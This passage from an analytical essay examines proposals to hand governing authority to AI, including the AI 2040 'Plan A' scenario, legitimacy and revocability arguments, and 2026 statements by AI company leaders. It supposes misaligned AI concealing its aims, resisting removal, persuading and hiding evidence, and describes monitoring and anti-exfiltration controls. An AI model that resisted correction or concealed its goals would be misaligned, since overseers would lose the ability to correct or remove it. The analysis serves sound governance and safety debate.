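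Judging the AI's record could also be hard. Suppose child poverty falls from 20% to 12% in the first ten years of AI rule. To decide whether the AI deserves credit, people would need to estimate what would have happened without it. They can do this roughly for central banks by looking at other countries and earlier years. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* argues that a superintelligence would change so much of the world that little would remain to compare it with, and that it could also influence the statistics used to judge it. A government could reduce the first problem by leaving some regions under human rule as a comparison, but this would work only as long as the AI had little influence over them.

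David Estlund gives a more basic objection. He argues that knowing better than everyone else what should happen doesn't make someone the boss, and he calls the mistake of thinking it does the expert/boss fallacy. A dietician may know exactly what her neighbours should eat, but she still has no right to empty their fridges. She needs a further justification, which Estlund thinks everyone with a reasonable outlook must be able to accept. A superintelligence would know more than any dietician, but its greater knowledge would not supply that justification.

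Estlund thinks democracy has authority partly because it tends to make better decisions than chance would, so a government that did no better would have a weak claim to obedience. He also accepts that people can sometimes be bound by an authority they have refused. In his example, a flight attendant directs passengers to help the injured after a plane crash, and one passenger refuses to take orders. Estlund argues that this passenger has a duty to obey anyway, because it would be wrong not to agree.

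A superintelligence could perhaps claim authority in the same way during an emergency that only it could manage. But the flight attendant's authority covers only the rescue and ends when the rescue does, so the example supports a short, limited handover but not a permanent one.

### Which errors matter

Estlund's distinction is also a reply to the argument that a superintelligence should decide because it would presumably make fewer mistakes than people at nearly every kind of judgement. As with the requests for medical treatment, someone has to choose how much each kind of mistake matters, and making fewer mistakes doesn't give anyone the right to make that choice.

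Suppose a welfare agency receives 1,000 claims, and an AI system estimates correctly how likely each one is to be genuine. It gives 900 claims a 90% chance, 60 claims a 30% chance and 40 claims a 10% chance. The agency could pay only the first group or the first two:

| Policy | Genuine claims refused | False claims paid | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the 900 likeliest claims | 22 | 90 | 112 |
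| Pay the 960 likeliest claims | 4 | 132 | 136 |

A system set to minimize the number of mistakes would treat refusing a genuine claim as being as bad as paying a false one, and would choose the first policy. If refusing a family that needs the money is four times as bad, the first policy does 22 × 4 + 90 = 178 units of harm and the second does 4 × 4 + 132 = 148, so the agency should choose the second policy even though it makes more mistakes. The system's estimates are equally good under both policies and don't determine how much worse a wrongful refusal is.

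As a machine gets better at judging claims, fewer remain doubtful, so the weight affects fewer decisions. A machine that knew for certain which claims were genuine would make no mistakes, and this disagreement would disappear. People would still disagree about who should be entitled to support and how much tax to raise for it, and they would have to decide those questions themselves because better detection can't answer them.

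Someone who believes that moral questions have correct answers might reply that a superintelligence would be better at finding those too. Perhaps it would, and then its advice would be worth hearing. But parties that disagree about taxes also disagree about how to judge whether an answer is right, so the superintelligence would have no measure of its accuracy that the losing side would accept. This makes its claim to moral expertise much harder to accept than its claim to know which applicants are lying.

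### Six conditions for legitimate authority

*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* turns such worries into six conditions. It mainly claims that theories of government assume rulers and ruled think in roughly similar ways and at roughly similar levels, which it calls "cognitive comparability". It tests each condition on an existing institution, where the gap in ability is limited, and then on a superintelligence with authority over one area. It assumes that the superintelligence at least tries to do its job.

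| Condition | Existing case | What a radical gap in ability does |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: citizens can accept the reasons for its power | Software that advises judges on sentences | Citizens can't follow the reasons |
| Accountability: it must explain itself and face penalties | Central banks | Overseers can't assess its explanations, and it may evade penalties |
| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Dictators in the Roman Republic | It could resist |
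| Non-domination: people can contest and restrain it | The European Commission | It could always interfere with them, even if it never did |
| Subsidiarity: it handles only what lower levels of government can't | National parliaments' objections to EU laws | It can nearly always show that it would do better |
| Resilience: its failure doesn't bring down everything else | Financial regulation after 2008 | Reliance on one authority leaves less variety and backup |

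The paper finds structural failures in four of the six: legitimacy, non-domination, subsidiarity and resilience. According to the paper, better institutions might fix subsidiarity and resilience, but legitimacy and non-domination would need new political theory. Accountability and corrigibility are also in serious doubt, though both depend partly on technical methods that could improve.

The argument about legitimacy depends on the difference between reasoning that people can't see and reasoning that they couldn't follow even if they saw all of it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a program that scored how likely offenders were to commit further crimes. The court required warnings about the program's limits and did not let its scores determine sentences. The program's workings were hidden because its developer claimed them as a trade secret, not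 because they were too difficult to follow. According to the paper, a superintelligence's reasoning would always be too difficult for people to follow, since a system that used only reasoning they can follow would lose the advantage that justified giving it power.

This last step is too quick, because solutions are often much harder to find than to explain. A system could search a billion possible tax codes, propose one that no person would have thought of, and defend it publicly with reasons that citizens could assess. It would still keep much of its advantage. Some of its best proposals might have no such defence, and a society that cared about legitimacy would have to do without them.

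Accountability fails differently under a superintelligence than at a central bank. Legislators can see whether inflation is near its target, question the head of the bank and appoint someone else. If the bank is secretive, they can still check inflation and replace its head. If overseers can't judge what a superintelligence has done, all three checks weaken together.

The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave with a kind master, for example, is still unfree. This is the most serious objection to the "God" version, because even an AI that was certain to be kind would have people entirely in its power.

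Limiting what an authority may handle is easier, but the limits are fragile. In 2012, twelve national parliaments objected that a proposed EU law on the right to strike should not be made at European level. Their objections obliged the European Commission only to review the proposal. The Commission withdrew it, but said this was because it lacked political support. A superintelligence would put much more strain on such a procedure, because it could show that it would do better at any task a lower level of government wanted to keep.

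The paper accepts that no existing institution fully meets these conditions. Failing one therefore can't be enough to disqualify a superintelligence, or it would also disqualify the European Commission. The objection to AI rule is that its failures would be larger and would occur together. The paper considers only a single superintelligence, and says that several with different objectives might do better on resilience and non-domination.

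### Whether people could take power back

If people could revoke a handover, much of Teslo's objection would weaken, because later generations could end the arrangement and voters would keep the final say. The AI would be more like a central bank than a king. Alexander's condition would also become less demanding, because people could act on weaker evidence of alignment if they could undo a mistake.

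A simple calculation shows how much less. Suppose good AI rule is worth 10 units more than continued human government, and permanent bad AI rule is worth 100 units less. If people remove a bad ruler, they lose only 5 units. The table gives the probability of alignment above which a handover is worth more on average than keeping human government. In the last column, human government itself has an expected loss of 20 units, perhaps because rival countries are racing to build weapons with AI.

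| Chance of removing a bad AI ruler | Required probability of alignment if human government is safe | Required probability if human government is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90.9% | 72.7% |
| 50% | 84.0% | 52.0% |
| 90% | 59.2% | Any |
| 100% | 33.3% | Any |

The invented numbers leave out legitimacy, but they show where people disagree. Someone who thinks human government would be disastrous once superintelligence exists can support a handover that looks reckless to someone who thinks humans could govern safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, opposes handover but considers every proposed alternative worse or too unstable to last, except not building superintelligent AI at all. If countries could agree not to build it, the dangerous column would no longer apply.

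The important part of the table is the chance of removing a *bad* ruler. A well-aligned AI might step down as soon as people asked, but they would have little need to ask. A badly aligned AI would have strong reasons to stay, and it would be better than people at persuasion, planning and hiding evidence. So the chance of removing it could be close to zero, even if it had handed back power in every rehearsal.

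The dictatorship of the Roman Republic shows how the same office can be revocable in one period and not in another. In an emergency, the Senate could have a dictator appointed for up to six months. According to tradition, Cincinnatus took office in 458 BC, won the war within sixteen days and resigned. He had rivals of similar ability and a reputation to protect. When Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC, no one in Rome could check him, and his opponents removed him only by killing him. No one could check a superintelligence from the start, and its opponents would not be able to kill it.

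People would also need to be able to govern after they took power back. Someone responding to *Three thoughts on civilisational handoff* argues that reviewing an AI's proposals would not keep people in practice, because they would only be judging its solutions. They would not practise coming up with options, deciding under pressure or carrying out decisions. In time they would also get worse at judging, because people learn to judge difficult work by doing it.

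Aviation has a similar problem with autopilots. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, because constant use of automation could weaken their skills. A government could likewise run its tax office or its courts without AI for a few weeks each year. The results would be worse during those weeks, and voters might object. But if the staff could no longer do the work, the country would find out while the AI would still take it back.

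## A staged plan for superintelligence: AI 2040

Alexander would hand power to an AI once people were convinced that it was aligned. *AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by a small research group called the AI Futures Project, proposes a way for people to stay in charge until then. Written by Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo, it tells the story of a world that delays superintelligence until 2040, a course it calls Plan A. A sympathetic review, *Plan A by AI 2040*, describes it as "halfway between a science fiction story and a proposed treaty".

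Plan A is a recommendation, whereas *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) was an attempt to predict events as accurately as possible. Its authors choose the US government's policies and predict what would follow. Alexander, who wrote some of the text but isn't one of the authors, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that in this scenario America makes only good choices, while other countries behave naturally and sometimes try to thwart America.

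| Time in the scenario | Who has the final say | What people have handed to AI | Who could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 2029 | The American and Chinese governments, each over its own companies | Ordinary tasks | Either government, by leaving the deal |
| Early 2030s | The two governments, which together limit how capable AI may be | More and more work and advice | Either government, by destroying new data centres |
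| Mid-2030s | The same governments, with human monitors over the AI systems | Most white-collar jobs and most research | Either government, at a huge economic cost |
| About 2040 | AI systems over nuclear weapons and coups, human leaders over other policy | The last word on the use of force | Probably nobody, unless the AI systems agree |

### Two governments take control of the chips

The AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2030 if the United States and China don't make a deal. In its AI 2040 scenario, the two countries agree in 2029 not to race for superintelligence. According to *Executive summary*, a digest of the plan, each country first declares its computing power and everyone stops training new models. Training resumes only after long negotiations.

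The two governments don't trust each other, so the deal has to hold even if one tries to cheat. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move nearly all of them into data centres that the other side's inspectors can enter. Alexander reports an estimate that the governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. AI 2040 calculates that a country training a military AI on the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

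That calculation depends heavily on the estimate. A country that hid 1.5% of its chips would have about 66 times as much computing power under inspection as in secret. If it hid 10%, it would have only 9 times as much. The equipment for monitoring the data centres doesn't exist yet, though Alexander expects it to take only a year or two to develop.

Under the deal, the American and Chinese governments would each regulate their own companies and check what the other is doing, with no world regulator above them. Washington could stop an American company from training a model but could not give orders to Beijing. Other countries, which Alexander calls "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers", would follow the rules in return for data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth. Most of the world's people would therefore have decisions about AI made by foreign governments instead of foreign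 companies.

It is unclear whether the two governments would keep such a deal. Alexander argues that China has a reason to sign, because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) quote Kokotajlo's comparison with the Second World War, when American and Soviet staff coordinated constantly even while Soviet spies stole Manhattan Project secrets. But the two countries had an enemy they both recognised, and their cooperation broke down soon after they defeated it. Plan A depends on leaders fearing their own AI systems about as much as they fear each other.

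### Public research and dozens of companies

Once training resumes, companies have to publish how they train their most advanced models, including the values they put into them, but conversations with customers stay private. Cotra, in *Total research transparency would be nice*, calls this openness the main way the regime would decide on its rules. It would let outside scientists find dangerous practices and let voters learn whether a company had trained its chatbot to favour a political party.

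Openness also lets dozens of companies in many countries catch up with the leaders. The two governments set a ceiling on how capable AI may be and raise it at the same rate for everyone. The plan is meant to prevent a few people, or even one, from controlling the world's only army of superintelligences for several months. Aligning the systems would not remove that danger, because they would serve whoever controlled them.

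This part of the plan does the most to keep power spread out, but it could weaken another part. Plan A relies on AI systems from different companies and countries to monitor each other, and if companies all copy the best published methods, their systems may have the same blind spots. A commenter in the Alignment Forum's discussion of *AI 2040* also warns that people might use newly published techniques to make models they have already downloaded dangerously capable.

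### Mutually assured compute destruction

If a deal to slow AI development collapsed, the race that followed would be much faster than the one before it. Countries keep building data centres while the deal lasts, so they would resume the race with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much computing power. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* compares this build-up to dry wood that a spark could set alight.

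*AI 2040* proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", an arrangement for destroying the data centres built since the deal if the deal breaks down. 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, describes two ways to do it. Each country could give its rival a switch to disable the new data centres it builds. Or each could build them in a third country, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. This resembles the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy*, where states threaten sabotage to deter each other from seeking dominance through AI, but here both sides agree to the means of destruction in advance.

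An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% without a deal, 10% if a deal holds, and 80% if it collapses and everyone races with the extra computing power. The deal then reduces the overall risk only if its chance of collapse is below about 29% (20/70). If destroying the new data centres cut the risk after a collapse to 30%, the deal would be worth trying even if it would probably fail. The true risk after a collapse would lie in between, because nobody can destroy published research, and better methods get more out of old chips. If that risk were 50%, the deal would reduce the overall risk as long as it was more likely to hold than to collapse.

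Forethought points out that this matters much more to someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% than to someone who already puts it at 99%, because a failed deal could greatly increase a 10% risk.

Compute destruction is a form of government by veto. Mowshowitz's review, *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, as noting that it would let any of a handful of actors shut down everyone's AI. Buterin prefers this to letting a few actors cut off people they dislike while exempting themselves. But this power belongs to a rival government, so citizens could not use it if they disliked what their own government was doing with AI.

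### The pause in the mid-2030s

In the middle of the decade, the two governments stop raising the ceiling when AI systems match the best human experts. They don't assume these systems are aligned. Guards search people leaving the data centres for storage devices, and network connections are so slow that copying a model out would take decades. Other AI systems watch for suspicious behaviour and refer it to human monitors, who can overrule them. Alexander accepts that none of this would contain a superintelligence, which is why the plan delays building one.

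The pause gives human and AI experts time to work out how to align a system smarter than themselves. Kokotajlo argues that a few months would not be enough. Some failures stay hidden because a misaligned system may conceal its aims, and researchers would probably have to stop and start again several times. He doubts that even a decade would be enough for people working without AI, but thinks a billion honest AIs doing research at 100 times human speed might do it in a few years.

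People keep their formal authority throughout this period but lose much of what supported it. Only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37. Everyone receives a "citizen's dividend", which rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. Because the dividend is tied to the amount of computing power, destroying the new data centres would also wipe out much of the public's income. A government would therefore find it very hard to carry out a threat to destroy them, and its rival would know this.

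Within a few years of the deal, nearly everyone would be in the position Kulveit and colleagues warn about, where the state no longer needs their work. Transparency and competition between companies would help, since no single firm could buy the government. But voters and politicians would rely on AI forecasts of which policies will work, which could leave them with little more than formal authority.

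Teslo objects more broadly that optimistic visions of the future hardly explain how people would remain useful to one another. Kokotajlo mainly answers that he expects people's material needs to be more than met. He calls the social upheaval "bewildering and scary" but says it could be good if governments choose the right policies. His answer addresses the fear of poverty much better than it addresses Teslo's objection.

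If alignment remains unsolved, Plan A allows the pause to continue indefinitely. In practice, waiting gets riskier each year. Alexander gives three reasons:

- Agreements decay. Russia suspended the New START nuclear treaty in 2023 and it expired in 2026, while the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- A secret project on hidden chips eventually catches up.
- Chips and methods improve until a university laboratory could train a dangerous system, and no inspector could find every laboratory.

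These deadlines could undermine the purpose of the delay. If governments saw the deal failing, they might declare the AI systems safe without good evidence because they had run out of time.

### What happens in 2040

In the scenario, final authority passes at least partly to AI. Alexander writes that once people are very certain that the systems are fully aligned, perhaps around 2040, "we hand over the sovereignty layer of government to them". People keep the "policy layer", so the American president and the leader of China still make day-to-day decisions. But an AI system would control the missiles, and it would refuse if someone attempted a coup or ordered a nuclear attack for no reason. The reason for the handover is that the remaining dangers would by then come from people. Alexander's post is a personal account that the authors have not endorsed, but Mowshowitz also describes the plan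 as passing the torch to AI in 2040.

This handover comes before superintelligence. The systems that take control are about as capable as the best human experts, and they decide when it is safe to build something smarter. In the scenario they start building it almost at once, though Alexander would let them wait until 2100. The two governments made this decision themselves in 2029, and it may be the most important one they give up.

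Alexander doesn't name a vote, court or legislature that would have to approve the handover, though the two governments would presumably have to agree, since they control the weapons. He also doesn't describe a way to take the authority back. He wants AI to prevent the collapse of the deal, among other dangers, so the systems would probably also control the switches that destroy data centres. Mowshowitz thinks people would have no leverage after the handover.

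Teslo calls *AI 2040* the most concrete account of handover, which is fair for its ending but not for the eleven years before it, when human governments can overrule every AI system and have no obligation to hand over anything. The handover is also narrower than the "God" version that Teslo thinks Alexander favours. People would still choose most goals and hold office, but they would lose the power to reverse a decision when it mattered most.

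Someone also has to define a coup. In April 1974 army officers overthrew Portugal's dictatorship, and the country held free elections a year later. An AI system that stopped every coup would have kept the dictatorship in power, while one that stopped only bad coups would have been choosing Portugal's government. The plan lets each country give its systems its own values, or leave that choice to companies and individuals. Alexander expects the systems to settle their conflicts through bargaining that people can't understand. China's systems might therefore protect the Communist Party's rule indefinitely, and its citizens would have no army left to win over.

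### Objections to the plan

The AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn's first reaction was that too many improbable things had to go right. A plan with five independent steps, each with a 60% chance of success, would succeed less than 8% of the time. *Plan A* puts the chance that something like it happens at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo sees about a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. Larsen (2026) points out in *Plan A* that nobody has publicly worked through a rival plan in as much detail, so the unlikely steps in other plans may be harder to see. Greenblatt adds that verification and openness would help even if governments did the rest badly. That is a good defence of the early stages, but a handover based on a badly run pause would be worse than no handover.

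Other critics doubt that China would agree. One critic, quoted by Mowshowitz, thinks China might accept equality with America but never a deal that locked in American superiority. Letting Chinese companies catch up would partly meet this objection but would make it harder to win support for the deal in Washington. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should instead regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Chinese developers build largely on American progress, so this would slow them down too.

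Naam objects to the power the plan would give governments at home. He accepts that AI 2040 is meant to prevent authoritarianism, but calls its proposals "profoundly authoritarian" because governments would decide who may use large amounts of computing power and would monitor how they used it. AI 2040 argues that it is more dangerous to let one to three companies choose AI systems' values in private. Which danger is greater depends mostly on how soon superintelligence would arrive without the plan. Buterin would side with the critics if AI were going to remain an ordinary technology, and would be closer to AI 2040's position if superintelligence were due in 2030, but he doesn't know which to expect.

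A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asks why a government that believed in superintelligence would leave it in private hands when it could take over the companies. This is a serious gap in the plan, which depends on many owners to keep power dispersed but first gives two governments the inspectors, chip registers and public support they would need to become the only owners.

Nate Soares of MIRI would rather stop AI development altogether. He expects people and AI systems working together on alignment to settle on wrong answers and go ahead anyway, though he thinks Plan A might produce enough warning signs to persuade leaders to stop. AI 2040 expresses sympathy for a complete shutdown, which it calls "Plan S", but argues that it would be unstable and hard to get countries to accept. Of the options it describes, only Plan S would keep the final decision in human hands for as long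 as it lasted.

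## The dispute among AI companies in autumn 2026

In *AI 2040*, two governments decide when to build superintelligence and how much authority to give it. In autumn 2026 those decisions were still mostly up to a few companies. Their leaders had begun to argue in public about whether people would stay in charge, though nearly all of them said people should.

Their statements mix what the speakers want with what they expect and what their companies' plans would bring about. Someone can oppose a handover, expect one anyway, and work on products that make it more likely.

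### Dean Ball's "silent consensus"

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, heads a small OpenAI team called Strategic Futures. In August, Ball (2026) argued in *Introducing Intelligence Age* that states may stop needing their people's work, taxes and obedience, and that people could then lose their influence even if they kept voting. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument. Ball is mainly concerned with who would hold power in the people's place.

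In October Ball gave a lecture at Harvard against what he called the AI industry's "silent consensus". He said most of the industry expects AI to become better than people at running companies and governments, and to take control of more and more of them. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people agree on this "because people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they think it is good. OpenAI published an adapted version of the lecture, *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), on its website on 18 November, with a note that the views were the author's own.

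Ball doubts the prediction mainly because of the labour market. He argues that if someone had described today's AI to believers five or ten years ago, they would have expected far more unemployment than there is. This is good evidence that they misjudged the speed of change, but weaker evidence about where the change leads, because employment figures don't measure who makes decisions. Ball accepts that he could be wrong. He said that if AI-run companies start to beat companies run by people, society may have to give up many of the basic principles of liberalism.

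His alternative is for people to use AI to extend their own abilities and to redesign institutions so that no company or small group can dominate the rest. The August essay proposes some principles for this. Human institutions should keep the leading role in directing world affairs, even if they take unfamiliar forms. When an AI system's action puts bystanders or their property at risk, the action should be traceable to a responsible person or to an organisation that people control.

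Tracing would give an injured person someone to sue, but it wouldn't give citizens much power over the state. Ball opens the essay with James Madison's doubt that "parchment barriers" can restrain power. In Ball's account, rulers were restrained by their need for soldiers and taxpayers, and he leaves his team to research what could replace that need.

### The Axios report and Amodei's reply

*AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios on 25 November, reported a "common view" inside Anthropic that humanity should give some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Unnamed people familiar with internal discussions described a consensus among some employees that people will, and in many cases should, safely hand over authority. These employees reasoned that once AI can prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing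 to let it do so becomes irrational or even unethical. An Anthropic spokesperson responded that chief executive Dario Amodei had often argued publicly for human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

The sourcing supports a fairly modest claim. A consensus among some employees could mean a dozen people or half the company, and readers can't ask unnamed sources what they meant by authority. The headline goes further than the sources, because the claim that handing over some decisions would lead to forfeiting free will came from critics. Mowshowitz calls the framing uncharitable at best, because anyone who lets an AI agent write software has already handed it some decisions. Axios stood by its report.

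Amodei replied on X the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, quotes him saying that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He compared government by AI to autocracy and argued that even if a central authority made decisions more efficiently, that would not justify giving up self-determination. This resembles Estlund's point that knowing better doesn't give someone the right to rule. By this reasoning, Amodei must also reject an AI ruler that governs well, whereas Alexander would accept one if people were convinced that it was aligned.

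Amodei distinguished AI that governs society from AI that does a particular task from start to finish, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He described his view of such tasks as mixed. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he thinks more freedom for AI is clearly desirable in many of these cases and will save many lives, but that he would consider slowing some uses to protect jobs and limiting how far AI may build more powerful AI by itself. *谁说人类该向AI交权？* (凤凰网, 2026), from a Chinese news site, adds that he thinks people may want to keep doing some things that AI does better, so that they still understand and control them.

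The first Axios article also quotes things Amodei said earlier. They are different kinds of statement:

| Earlier remark | Kind of statement | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| People will want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI (February 2026) | A wish | Mostly tasks, such as driving |
| Democracies may need fully autonomous weapons if adversaries deploy them first (February 2026) | A conditional recommendation | A state's use of force |
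| AI systems will lead research and order humans around (November 2024) | A prediction | Laboratory work |
| AI systems might distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people (2024) | One possible future | Who gets what |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei's reply did not address these remarks. None of them directly contradicts it, and he had also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions. The remarks about weapons and resources are the hardest to fit with his distinction. Firing a weapon may be a task, but an army that doesn't depend on soldiers obeying orders removes one of the restraints on government that Ball describes. Deciding who gets what is a large part of what parliaments do. Even if the AI systems' choices were derived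 from human values, as Amodei suggested they could be, people would still be unable to change the result. But he was describing a possible economy, not necessarily recommending it.

### When a task becomes part of governing

Amodei's distinction fits driving and drug design well, because the passenger chooses the destination and a regulator can test the drug before patients take it. It fits analysis and drafting for a government much less well.

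Suppose a ministry asks an AI system to prepare a bill to reduce child poverty. The system considers 40 possible schemes and recommends three. Ministers pick one, the system drafts the text, and parliament passes it. The system has only completed a task, and humans made every official decision.

One way to measure how much of the decision the system made is to count yes-or-no questions, each of which halves the number of options. Choosing one of 40 schemes takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3, questions. The system settled about 3.7 of them by cutting the list to three, and the ministers settled the other 1.6, so the system made about 70% of the decision. This figure overstates the system's influence if most of the 37 rejected schemes were obviously bad, and understates it if the system also drew up the original list and wrote the estimates that persuaded the ministers.

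Civil servants already have this kind of influence, but a minister who distrusts their shortlist can ask another department, an academic or an unhappy official what is missing. If the ministry, the treasury, the opposition and the newspapers have each automated a task using the same few AI models, perhaps nobody has looked for a scheme missing from the shortlist.

Amodei's distinction holds for formal authority but weakens for real authority as people lose other ways of doing the work. His remark about keeping some activities in human hands suggests a partial remedy. A parliament's staff could prepare one bill in ten without AI to stay in practice, as pilots do by flying by hand. This would also show members what the AI tends to leave out.

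### What the other leaders want and expect

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, warned the United Nations Security Council in September that people might no longer understand or control what AI systems decide. He called for human control and international oversight. In November he said that gradually handing society's future to AI was a "terrible idea". He also said that offering people a cure for cancer in return for all their control over the future would be "a terrible sales pitch".

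On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept handing society over to AI. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO怒斥“让AI接管人类意志”说法荒谬，顺手讽刺同行全在演戏* (2026) reports that Wang also found it hard to imagine people controlling unrestrained recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human involvement.

*Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, sided with Amodei against other companies' slogans. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, rejected the "silent consensus" that Ball had described. Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, proposed using AI to monitor and control other AI, and keeping aligned systems far enough ahead that misaligned ones never become capable enough to endanger the world.

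| Speaker | What he wants | What he expects or fears |
|---|---|---|
| Altman (OpenAI) | People keep control over their future | AI could make decisions that people don't understand or control |
| Ball (OpenAI) | Human institutions keep primacy | States may stop needing their people, but displacement is not inevitable |
| Barak (OpenAI) | People keep control of AI | On the present path, they quickly lose it |
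| Amodei (Anthropic) | Democratic processes govern AI | AI that builds AI too freely could advance faster than people can control |
| Wang (Meta) | No handover of society | People could hardly control unrestrained self-improvement |
| Elon Musk (SpaceXAI) | Technology that joins brains to computers gives people a continued advantage | Superintelligence leaves people "like pet Labradors" |

The speakers disagree much less about what they want than the headlines suggested. Most of them also describe how they might not get it, so denying that someone *wants* a handover does little to answer Ball's complaint that people in the industry *expect* one.

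Amodei accused some rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", meaning that they repeat phrases about human control while selling products that automate as much as anyone's. The charge is fair about their products, but it also applies to Anthropic, which sells agents that do more and more work without supervision.

All these companies have a commercial reason to promise human control, since it reassures customers, voters and regulators. OpenAI and Meta also gain if customers believe that Anthropic wants machines in charge. Anthropic had sold shares to the public six days before Amodei's reply, and on the day of the reply its shares dipped below their level on the day of the sale. Microsoft sells AI to businesses that may worry about losing control of it, and Musk owns companies that build AI and brain implants. Mills reports that some AI leaders privately fear that talk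 of handing over decisions is feeding a public backlash. That week Wes Moore, the governor of Maryland and a possible presidential candidate, said God had given dominion over the Earth to humanity, "not to robots, not to agents".

These motives are a reason to give everyone's public statements less weight. They don't help much in judging which speakers are sincere, because each has a similar motive.

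### What the companies tell their models

Anthropic and OpenAI publish documents that describe how their models should behave. In the January 2026 version of its constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks the model not to undermine appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development, and to put this ahead of its other values, including its broader ethics. Claude may object to an instruction or refuse to take part in something it considers wrong, but it should not lie, sabotage work or try to escape to avoid correction. Anthropic writes that it expects to allow AI systems more independence as trust in them grows, but urges extreme caution about giving them power that nobody can take back.

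The late-2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on a chain of command, in which OpenAI's rules come first, then the instructions of developers who build products on the model, then those of users. Under the spec, the model should not adopt goals of its own, such as preserving itself, avoiding shutdown or gathering resources. Both companies revise these documents, so later versions may differ.

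The companies differ mainly in how much they rely on the model's character. Anthropic wants Claude to have good values and to accept correction in case training has got those values wrong. OpenAI wants the model to pursue only what legitimate instructions imply. If training succeeded, either approach would leave a company able to correct its model. Neither document gives the public a way to correct the company, so both address human control over the models much more than who governs. A written rule only sets an aim for training, and the cheating rates of current models show that training can miss it.

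### Whether rejecting handover is a plan

Mowshowitz thinks most leaders of AI companies know that handover is deeply unwanted but have nothing better to offer, a position he summarizes as "The Plan is No Plan". He says they talk of doing something democratic and hope that people, helped by wiser AI, will work out the rest.

Barak's proposal is one of the more specific ones. He would improve present methods of alignment and monitoring step by step while holding progress to a safe rate, but he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce that limit. Mowshowitz praises the proposal but sees the same gap in it as in the others. Amodei accepts that people may want limits on self-improvement, but he doesn't say where they should lie either.

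The best reply is that people rarely have a complete plan for a new kind of government. Britain came to be governed by an elected parliament over centuries, through partial fixes that nobody designed as a whole. Ball's tracing rule, Barak's monitoring and Amodei's limits could each be such a fix. But with this method people need time to notice and correct mistakes, and the companies' own work is shortening that time. The reply is therefore much stronger from someone who also supports an enforceable limit on the speed of development.

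Competition could also push companies toward a handoff that their leaders oppose. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, writing as "roon", who says it is easy to oppose a handoff in principle. In roon's view, whatever goal an organisation starts with, it ends up bringing the handoff closer and "giving more of oneself to it", because betting on AI has been such a reliable way to succeed. If that is right, leaders' stated wishes will reveal very little about what their companies will do.

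Williams doubts the disavowal, arguing that support for handover is a reasonable inference from Amodei's writing and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. One reply is that Amodei's writing, like the remarks Axios collected, mixes predictions with wishes. Mowshowitz also checked the disavowal against Amodei's other public statements and found it consistent with them. The closest thing to an exception was a slide from a 2023 company presentation, which Mowshowitz doubts had full corporate approval. This is a good defence of Amodei's consistency, but it doesn't answer the point about Anthropic's other leaders, because Amodei's denial can't establish what they want.

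Another objection applies even if Amodei is sincere. In *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, Lovely (2026) argues that a truly democratic approach is incompatible with building machines to replace people, since nobody voted for that and people would not if asked. Amodei could answer that democracies rarely vote on a technology before it exists, and that elected governments can regulate or stop his company. That answer works for most inventions, but less well for one that could remove voters' power to change their minds later, which is the danger Amodei himself gives as a reason to reject AI rule.

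The critics have interests too. Mowshowitz, Williams and Lovely publish newsletters, and a quarrel between famous companies attracts readers. This gives them an incentive to make strong claims, though their stake is much smaller than a share in an AI company.

### How much of AI development is automated

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, is concerned that AI could take over the work of developing AI inside the companies. It wants governments to find out quickly how far this has gone, through reports on how much of the development process is automated. Apollo could gain work from closer scrutiny of AI companies, but the reports would also help to show what the leaders' plans are producing, which their statements leave unclear.

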